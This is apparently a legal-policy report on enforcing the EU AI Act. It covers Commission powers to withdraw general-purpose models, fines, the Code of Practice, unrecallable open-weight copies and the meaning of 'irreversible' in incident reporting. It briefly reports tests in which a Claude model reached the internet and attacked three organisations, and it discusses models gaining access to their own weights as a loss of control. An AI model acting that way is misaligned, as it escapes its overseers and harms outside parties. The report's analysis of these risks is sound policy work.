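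These figures may understate the number of working authorities, because a country can choose its authorities before the Commission lists a contact point. They are also several months old, but Denmark had still not appointed its national supervisor when the transparency rules began to apply in August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the "delayed establishment" of national governance and late technical standards as reasons why complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected.

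The authorities responsible for enforcement may lack staff who can examine AI systems. LexisNexis describes capacity constraints and warns that cooperation between regulators in different sectors and countries will be difficult. At EU level, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Brussels unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before its new powers began. By October, critics were attacking the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office responsibility for many more systems and requires that it receive "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

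The shortage does little harm while there are few rules to enforce, and countries have until December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk requirements. If they are late again, the EU-wide procedure will also work less well, because a country without a working authority cannot properly examine another country's measure within three months. Its failure to object may mean only that nobody read the notice. It also has nobody to carry out the measure on its own market after the three months.

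## How the European Commission can withdraw a general-purpose model

A national recall of the hospital's scheduling tool would not withdraw the general-purpose model it runs on. The EU has a separate procedure for that. The law firm Orrick (2024) describes the Commission's jurisdiction over general-purpose models as exclusive, and the Commission exercises it through its AI Office.

One model can be built into thousands of products across all 27 EU countries, and few national authorities could examine it properly. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed EU data protection law. But if the AI Office is slow, no national authority can take over the case.

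The Act also regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most advanced models are classed as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The hypothetical developer's large model used twenty times the computing power at which the original Act presumes systemic risk, so the developer has both sets of duties.

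### Evaluating the model

The Commission can first ask a provider for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult the AI Board but does not need its approval.

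The Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations and fines on 20 July 2026. It had held a four-week public consultation on the draft that spring, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), evaluators may get access to the model's weights, the servers that host it and anything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This is a sensible precaution because a provider that knew the tests could prepare its model for them.

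### Three measures, one of them with a test

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
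- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The demanding test appears only in the second item. Read literally, the article lets the Commission request a withdrawal without evaluating the model. The Commission could even do so for a model with no systemic risk, for example because the provider refuses to publish a training summary.

That would be odd, because the Commission would need stronger evidence to ask for a better safety filter than to withdraw the whole model. A court could avoid this result by relying on the words "necessary and appropriate" and on the general EU principle of proportionality, so that the Commission could withdraw a model only if nothing milder would work. In practice, a withdrawal on safety grounds would then need evidence about as strong as the second item requires, but it would not have to come from a formal evaluation. This seems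 the better reading, because there may be no time for an evaluation in an emergency. No case on this has reached the courts yet.

The article also doesn't define withdrawal or recall, and the Act defines them only for AI systems. They presumably mean the same for models. But the Act's definition of making a product available on the market includes models, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, so it is fairly clear what the Commission can restrict.

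The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure, but it doesn't have to. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law. A binding commitment is usually the best outcome for customers because they keep the model, but its value depends on what the provider promises, and the article sets no standard for that. The July rules let the Commission reopen a closed case about a fine if the provider breaks a binding commitment or the risk changes significantly.

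Article 93 contains no deadlines, unlike the national procedure for AI systems, so the Commission could talk to a model's provider for a year.

### Is a "request" an order?

The Commission "may request" a withdrawal, whereas national authorities "require" one. But under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure, up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or denies evaluators access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1 percent for those cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's explanation that fines are meant to make providers' obligations enforceable, including compliance with requested measures.

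A request is therefore binding in that a developer can be punished for ignoring it, but the Commission cannot carry out the measure itself. It cannot switch off a developer's servers, especially not those in the United States.

Suppose the developer pays the fine and stays on the EU market. The maximum fine, 3 percent of its annual turnover, is about eleven days' revenue. If the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would take about seven maximum fines in a year to make staying more expensive than leaving for that year. The Commission could probably fine it repeatedly, because each new refusal is arguably a new failure to comply. But before each fine, the Commission would have to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer could also ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce each fine, although they could increase it instead.

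Daily penalties would work better, but it is doubtful whether the Commission can impose them here. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and the July rules contain time limits for such payments, but neither text clearly creates the power to impose them. The AI Office does have this power for the AI systems it supervises, so it could put more pressure on the developer over its chatbot than over the model inside the chatbot.

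The July rules contain one power to give orders. Before it opens a case about a fine, the Commission may "order interim measures", such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

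The Commission's power to order interim measures is the closest EU equivalent to an emergency shutdown order, but it may not survive a challenge in court. The Commission adopted the rules containing this power under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and fine proceedings. Implementing rules are not supposed to create substantial new powers, and a provider could reasonably argue that these do. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the provider for the original infringement instead.

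The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes similar time limits in a further draft of procedural rules.

### What developers have promised in the Code of Practice

Many large developers have also promised, in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, to withdraw dangerous models without waiting for a request. The Code is a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the most prominent company that did not sign.

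Under the Code's safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, a signatory may continue developing, supplying or using a model only while it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and then reassess the risks before continuing. It must also keep the model off the market, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.

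This goes further in one respect than the third item in Article 93, which concerns only the market. A signatory whose unreleased model became too dangerous would have to stop using it internally until the risk was acceptable again. The weakness is that each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them, much as developers would have chosen their own shutdown conditions under SB 1047. The people who signed an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complain that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims.

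The Commission cannot fine a developer merely for breaking the Code, but a breach would make it much harder for the developer to show that it was managing systemic risk as the Act requires. The Commission must also take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### The hospital when the model is withdrawn

Suppose that in 2027 the AI Office evaluates a developer's large model and finds that it readily helps amateurs attack power grids. New safeguards fail, and the Commission requests that the developer withdraw the model from the EU market. The developer complies and stops providing the model to European customers.

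That night the scheduling tool sends the hospital's waiting list to the model and gets an error message, although nothing is wrong with the tool and no authority has objected to it. Sending the list to the developer's American servers would not help, because the withdrawal concerns supply to customers in the EU, wherever the servers are. Hospitals in the United States could keep using the model.

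Neither Article 93 nor the July rules require the Commission or the developer to warn businesses that depend on a model about its withdrawal. The Act does require developers to give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation about what the models can and cannot do. This duty exists to help those companies understand the models. It could arguably cover notice of an upcoming withdrawal, but a developer might satisfy it by updating a web page.

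The software company's best protection is therefore its contract with the developer, and the hospital's is its contract with the software company. If those contracts don't cover notice, it is quite possible that nobody has a clear legal duty to tell the hospital. The provider's duty to inform deployers when it withdraws a high-risk system would not apply, because the tool is probably not high-risk and has not broken any rule.

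The software company also has no right to be heard before the withdrawal. Under the July rules, a company that builds on a model gets a say only if its own complaint led to a case about a fine and the Commission wants to close that case. The software company could still write to the AI Office, which might agree to a slower withdrawal. The word "restrict" is flexible, so the Commission could presumably ask the developer to refuse new customers at once but serve existing ones for another month. That would be reasonable if the risk were growing slowly, but not if attackers were already using the model.

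In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to write their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting. Companies should also rehearse a move to a second provider. For the scheduling tool, the rehearsal matters more than the setting, because another model might produce a timetable that looks fine but breaks a rule about rest periods.

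The AI Office won't have its full powers over models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### The record since August 2026

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received one, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

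The Commission's most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, and arose from the Hugging Face break-in and from tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that it demanded information from both companies in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

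Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It does not appear to have requested any measure under Article 93 or fined any model provider by then.

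Four months is not long for the Commission. Christoph notes that it opened cases against several large platforms soon after the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to them, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Staffing may slow the Commission further. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit in July.

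The AI Act's exemption for research is also a legal obstacle, because both companies' models were being tested when they attacked outsiders. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory could support a fine, but it is a poor basis for a withdrawal, because a model that was never released cannot be withdrawn from the market. For unreleased models, the Commission would have to request safer testing under the second item in Article 93, which it can do only after an evaluation.

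## Copies that a shutdown or recall cannot reach

A developer can fully comply with an order to shut down or withdraw its model while copies keep running on other people's computers. Those people may have downloaded, stolen or modified the weights, or they may run the model in a country where nobody will enforce the order. SB 1047, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the EU AI Act treat these copies differently, and the treatment usually depends on a few words in each text.

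### Weights published for download

When the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could disable them worldwide because it hosted them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) contrasts this with published weights, which developers can no longer control.

Developers can lose the ability to recall a model within hours of releasing it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and soon deleted it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online. Microsoft deleted the model without being ordered to, and a regulator would probably not have acted faster.

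Popular models spread much further. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942.1 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and 476 million of Meta's Llama models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. Download counts don't show how many copies are in use, because automated software inflates them by fetching the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand servers counts only once. Nobody could use such data to list the copies to recall.

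SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), limited its shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which left out downloaded copies. But its final text also required developers, before release, to take reasonable care to ensure that a derivative's actions could be "accurately and reliably" attributed to that derivative, as far as reasonably possible. This might have helped investigators trace an attack to a downloaded copy, though not stop it. Developers also had to report an "inadvertent release" of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. They would have had to report a mistake like Microsoft's if the model had been large and dangerous enough.

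The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer their technology through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could argue that a download page is a similar mechanism, but a court would probably disagree, because both of the bill's examples describe access to a model the company itself runs. A developer that only published weights would then have no duties under the Act, however powerful its model.

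DHS could change this when it updates the definitions each year. The U.S. House of Representatives' text requires DHS to consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", but doesn't specify whether open release should make coverage more or less likely. The bill might also cover a cloud company that hosts someone else's published model, if the company earned at least $500 million a year from that model. DHS could then order the company to stop the copies it hosts.

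The EU AI Act covers open-weight models more clearly. Under Article 3, a model is "made available on the market" when someone supplies it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's guidelines include supply through a "public catalogue, hub or repository". Open-source developers may be exempt from some of the Act's duties, but the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they still have the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

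The Commission can therefore request the withdrawal of an open-weight model. The hypothetical developer could comply by deleting the smaller version of its model from the model-sharing site, but several thousand people would still have copies. For a recall, the developer would have to ask these people to stop using their copies, but it doesn't know who most of them are.

### Stolen and leaked weights

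SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their model weights against hackers, including "advanced persistent threats" (highly skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services). Its shutdown duty would not have covered stolen copies.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could issue an order if a model gained access to its own weights without permission, because it could treat this as a loss of control, but a person's theft of the same weights would not be sufficient grounds. If the stolen copy later caused a disaster, the bill would let DHS give orders to "the covered entity at issue". That would normally be the developer, which could shut down its own copies but not the thief's.

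EU product law is also poorly suited to stolen models. A thief who keeps a model for private use supplies it to nobody, so there is nothing to withdraw from the market. A thief who sells access to it in the EU does supply it, but the AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and a thief has done neither. Criminal law is more useful in both cases, because the police can seize the thief's computers if they can find them. If the thief publishes the weights, seizing those computers will not retrieve the copies other people have made.

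### Modified versions that other people run

Many people download models from someone other than the original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, found that 7 percent of model downloads on the site went to models at least two modifications away from the original. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on the site whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. Other users had repackaged each of these models 2.4 times on average, and the repackaged versions stay available when the one they were made from disappears.

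In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a developer's model can end up in other companies' products under a new name. The committee added that these derivatives are much harder to trace than a piece of equipment and can take months to replace.

Under SB 1047, someone who modified a downloaded copy would have had a shutdown duty only if they spent enough on further training to count as a developer too. The bill would not have required anyone to be able to shut down most modified copies.

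The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems "developed utilizing" more than $100 million of computing power. A cheaply modified version of the hypothetical developer's $150 million model arguably qualifies, because the original training was part of that version's development. But few people who run modified models earn $500 million a year from them.

Under the EU guidelines that Freshfields describes, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most modifications use far less. The Commission could still turn to the original developer, but Article 93 refers only to "the model" and doesn't specify whether that includes a retrained copy. Even if it does, the original developer could not delete the copy.

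National authorities have a better option if someone has built a product on the modified model. The product is an AI system with its own provider, so an authority can order its recall, though only one product at a time.

### Models hosted abroad

The location of the company that controls the servers matters more than the location of the servers themselves. A foreign company with no staff or money in the United States can ignore an American order more easily than a company in California can.

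On paper, all three laws could apply to foreign companies, but enforcement is difficult. SB 1047 defined a developer by what it had trained, regardless of its location. The AI Kill Switch Act also sets no location requirement, and would let DHS investigate outside the United States where "consistent with applicable law". According to the European Commission, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

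Italy's action against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek illustrates this, although it used data protection law and not the AI Act. On 30 January 2025, the Italian data protection authority ordered the two companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. According to its announcement, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante privacy, 2025), the companies claimed that they did not operate in Italy and were not subject to EU law. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* reports that the app had already gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website was still accessible. Romano adds that people who had already registered could still use the service.

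The order applied to the companies' service, not to the model's weights. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed DeepSeek R1 as a model that users could download and run on their own computers. The order still served the Italian authority's purpose, because someone who runs the model privately need not send any data to DeepSeek. It would have achieved very little if the authority had been worried about what the model could do.

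According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026 with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a private copy, a shutdown order to DeepSeek would not have interrupted the attack.

### What officials can still do

When the developer cannot stop a copy, officials can turn to the websites that distribute it, the businesses that use it or the companies that supply its computing power.

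**Removing files from hosting sites.** The EU's 2019 regulation on product checks lets authorities require the removal of online content about a product if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. The AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems, so it is uncertain whether a bare file of weights is covered. Sites can also remove files voluntarily, as Hugging Face did in early October 2026 with a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that other modified models from the same uploader were still available in November.

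Hosting sites could probably do more to remove repackaged versions. According to 10a Labs, three accounts published 52 percent of those it found, so a site could remove many of them by closing a few accounts. But copies on other sites and on private computers would keep running.

A ban on commercial use would persuade most reputable companies to stop using a model, but hobbyists and criminals could carry on. The United States has not gone that far with Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a US preference for procurement bans and technical defences. A procurement ban leaves private companies free to use the model. Trade sanctions can also leave copies available. The US Entity List restricts exports to Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, but anyone can still download the model.

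EU authorities can act against deployers by ordering a business to stop using an AI system that breaches the AI Act. The Trump administration has considered a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on the Chinese model Qwen. Either measure works only if the authority or the company knows which model is inside a product. Neither would cover people who use a model privately at home, because the AI Act does not count them as deployers and the disclosure rule would apply only to companies.

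**Cutting off computing services.** ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the United States restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers in November 2026. A government could similarly require cloud companies to refuse customers who run a particular model, but the companies would have to find out what their customers were running.

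This would work best against the largest models, which need powerful servers, but it would leave most downloaded models untouched. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and many models of that size run on a laptop. The hypothetical developer's smaller model needs only one good workstation, so a cloud company could not stop it from running.

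### Should the law exempt published weights?

A shutdown duty that excludes published weights exempts the releases that are hardest to take back. If two developers have equally dangerous models, the one that hosts its model must be able to switch it off, while the one that publishes its weights, which nobody can reverse, may have no duties at all under the AI Kill Switch Act.

The models that a recall cannot reach are increasingly capable. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power.

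Defenders of the exemption can reply that nobody should be responsible for controlling what other people hold. A toaster manufacturer must announce a recall, but it cannot enter customers' homes to collect the toasters. No developer could comply with a duty to shut down every downloaded copy, so the duty would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

Open release also has benefits that hosted access lacks. Companies told the congressional investigators that they chose Chinese open-weight models partly because they were cheap and easy to customise. Researchers also use open-weight models heavily, including non-Chinese ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found open-weight models in 87.2 percent of the 2026 papers it examined that used several model families, although including a model in a comparison does not mean that the research depended on it. A hospital with its own copy can keep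 patients' data on its own machines, and it will not lose its timetable when somebody shuts down a hosted model. But because the hospital controls the copy, the copy is also hard to recall.

The exemption's defenders are right about the shutdown duty itself, because requiring developers to shut down copies they cannot reach would not stop those copies. The danger of irreversible release is a better argument for checks before publication, and whether those checks should include a ban is a separate question. But the exemption could be narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, because a developer that discovers a serious danger in a model it has published can still delete its own files, warn the authorities and help hosting sites identify other copies.

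## What "irreversible" means in definitions of a serious incident

In the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, "irreversible" describes damage to infrastructure and helps determine which accidents companies must report. Those reports matter for recalls because they are one of the main ways an authority learns that a system is dangerous. A model's release is irreversible in the everyday sense once people have downloaded it, but the definition does not use the word that way.

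### Four categories of harm

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm in one of four categories. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The table is based on Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act. The amendment did not change the definition.

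| Category of harm | Must it be serious? | Must it be irreversible? | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's death, or harm to a person's health | Yes, for harm to health | No | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | 2 days |
| Breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | The text does not require it | No | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |
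| Harm to property or the environment | Yes | No | 15 days |

Only the infrastructure category requires the harm to be irreversible. Critical infrastructure means the assets, networks and systems needed for an essential service, such as electricity, drinking water or health care.

The deadlines are outer limits that run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm or probably did. It may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall.

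A provider has ten days to report that its system killed someone but only two to report that it wrecked a power substation, so the deadlines do not simply follow the gravity of the harm. The shorter deadline may exist because the same system could be running in other substations.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it will have little effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

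### Where the phrase came from

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 already contained the words "serious and irreversible disruption", but it also covered incidents that "might have led" to one of the listed harms. A provider whose system had almost destroyed a power station would probably have had to report the near miss. This broader coverage partly made up for the word "irreversible", which narrows the infrastructure category. The final Act keeps that word but covers only incidents that actually lead to one of the harms.

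In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its own definitions, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* reproduces. An "AI hazard" is an event that could cause harm. An "AI incident" causes actual harm, including any disruption of critical infrastructure. A "serious AI incident" includes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of that infrastructure. This wording is nearly the same as in the 2021 proposal, and the OECD probably took it from there.

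The requirement that a disruption be irreversible causes fewer problems in the OECD's definitions, where an outage that engineers repair still counts as an AI incident and can be recorded as one. The AI Act neither defines ordinary incidents nor requires anyone to report them. Article 73 does not cover a reversible disruption of infrastructure unless another category of harm applies.

### The Commission's tests

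Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November.

The draft treats "serious" and "irreversible" as separate conditions. A disruption can be serious because it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure, or causes "disruption in social and economic activities". Almost any large outage meets the last of these criteria, so the definition excludes disruptions mainly by requiring them to be irreversible.

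To decide whether a disruption is irreversible, the European Commission would take into account whether:

- someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the disruption has destroyed specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- it has contaminated water, soil or air;
- essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are lost or corrupted and nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them;
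- it has permanently disabled a critical point in a network, such as a rail junction or substation, and repair or replacement would take years;
- it has destroyed a satellite that would typically take years to replace.

Some of these losses can be reversed. Engineers can rebuild a substation, and most countries could pay for another satellite. The draft often uses "irreversible" to mean very slow or difficult to reverse, which is sensible because a literal reading would leave the category almost empty.

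The tests differ, though, on how slow recovery must be. Suppose a disruption destroys a substation's transformer and the replacement takes eight months to arrive. The transformer is specialised equipment that is not readily available, but the repair will not take years. The provider would probably still have to report the disruption, because the draft lists factors to consider, not conditions that must all be met. The contamination test specifies no period, so it could cover a cloud of gas that disperses in an afternoon.

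The disruption itself must be irreversible; a permanent consequence is not enough. For example, a rail stoppage is reversible if the trains run again, even if a student missed an exam because of it and never gets another chance to take it.

Providers may not know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. Technicians can spend weeks trying to recover a damaged database. Under a literal reading of Article 73, the two-day period might not begin until they give up, because until then the provider is not aware of an irreversible disruption. The draft avoids this by stating that a provider "should" submit an initial report if it is still unclear after two days whether the disruption is irreversible.

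Under this rule, authorities would also receive reports of some disruptions that turn out to be reversible. The provider of a railway's control system would not have to report a failure that engineers fixed within a day. But if the engineers were unsure on the second day whether they could restore the system, and then restored it on the fourth, the authority would already have an initial report. The draft has no procedure for withdrawing such a report.

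The European Commission does not appear to have published final guidance by early December 2026, so the draft's tests remain provisional. Its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus still listed the guidance as under preparation. The draft is unfinished, with several lists that end in empty brackets. Postponing the high-risk rules made the guidance less urgent. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that industry had widely criticised the Act for leaving many terms in the definition undefined or vague. "Irreversible" will stay undefined until the Commission or a court settles its meaning.

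### Cybersecurity law requires only severe disruption

The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. According to the draft guidance, they must report an incident that has caused "or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption of their services. The disruption does not need to be irreversible. Organisations send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

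Two other EU laws are similar. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive gives operators of essential services 24 hours to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services or could do so. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have also had to report "severe incidents" that affect the products' security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

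Under the draft guidance, if a provider learns that its AI system caused a severe disruption that a customer has reported under NIS2, it should treat the disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act, but only if the disruption is irreversible. The cybersecurity authority would therefore learn of a repaired outage, but the AI authority might not.

A further exemption could leave the infrastructure category covering very little. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems of a type listed in Annex III need to report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. The draft applies this exemption to AI safety components in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure. One of its examples of a reportable breach is a system that rations electricity by systematically cutting off low-income areas. If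 a similar system burned out the grid's transformers, the provider would not have to report the incident to the AI authorities under the draft's reading, even if people died.

That reading is doubtful. The exemption depends on whether the provider has equivalent duties, and a software company that supplies a grid operator may have none. The draft's passage about providers who learn of a customer's NIS2 report also seems pointless if such providers never have to report disruptions. The Commission should resolve this contradiction in the final version, because these systems are the most likely to disrupt infrastructure.

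### A blackout, two lost registries and a leak

In the following cases, the AI system is high-risk and its provider is a private software company without equivalent duties under other laws.

Suppose a system that balances a country's electricity supply disconnects several power stations by mistake, leaving the whole country without power for ten hours. No equipment is damaged, and operators restart the grid. This is a serious disruption but not an irreversible one, so the infrastructure category does not apply.

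The provider may still have to report the blackout if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. If someone who depends on a ventilator at home dies because the power is out, the system has indirectly led to a death. The draft's examples of serious harm to health include temporary impairment of a body function and a condition that prolongs a hospital stay. A single patient with a complication could make the blackout reportable even though the loss of power to millions of people did not. But the provider would have to learn about that patient, and it would have up to 15 days to report instead of two.

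Suppose a government uses an AI system to assess benefit claims, and the system deletes the civil registry, which records births, marriages and deaths. Staff restore the registry from the previous night's backup and re-enter one day's records from paper forms. Because the loss is reversible, the provider does not have to report it as a disruption of infrastructure. The provider might still have to report a breach of fundamental rights if the loss stopped many people from receiving benefits.

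If the system had also deleted the backups, and the paper forms no longer existed, the registry would be permanently lost. That would clearly meet the draft's test for essential records, and the provider would have two days to report it. The AI system would have done almost the same thing in both cases, and an authority would want to know about the fault in either. The cases differ mainly in how well the government had protected its backups. The definition therefore makes the reporting duty depend partly on how well prepared the victim was, which is little evidence of how dangerous the system is.

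An unreported incident may also leave less evidence. Until the provider has informed the authorities of a serious incident, Article 73 prohibits it from altering the system in ways that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives changes to log files as an example. If the registry was restored and the incident was not reportable, this rule would not stop the provider from overwriting the logs.

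The hospital in the running example could face the same problem if the high-risk version of its scheduling tool, the one that chooses nurses, overwrote patient records in the hospital's database. Under the draft, the hospital should tell the software company within 24 hours. If the company does not answer within another 24 hours, the hospital has to report the incident itself. Whether there is anything to report under the infrastructure category depends on whether the hospital can restore the records from backups.

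Leaking model weights, by contrast, does not itself disrupt a power grid or a hospital. It is also hard to call the leak harm to property, because the draft requires damage that makes the property unusable for its purpose, and the developer still has a working model. The leak would become a serious incident under Article 3(49) only if it led to one of the listed harms, perhaps months later and through someone unknown to the developer.

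### Incident definitions for the most advanced models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers leaks more directly. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, so the draft guidance refers model developers to the Code for their duty under Article 55. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights. The breach does not have to cause harm or be irreversible.

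For developers that did not sign the Code, the Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding.

Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code also covers near misses, which the AI Act never mentions. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must reassess its whole safety framework. According to act legal, a serious incident report should also include data on near misses that may be connected to the incident. But the developer does not have to file a report for a near miss alone.

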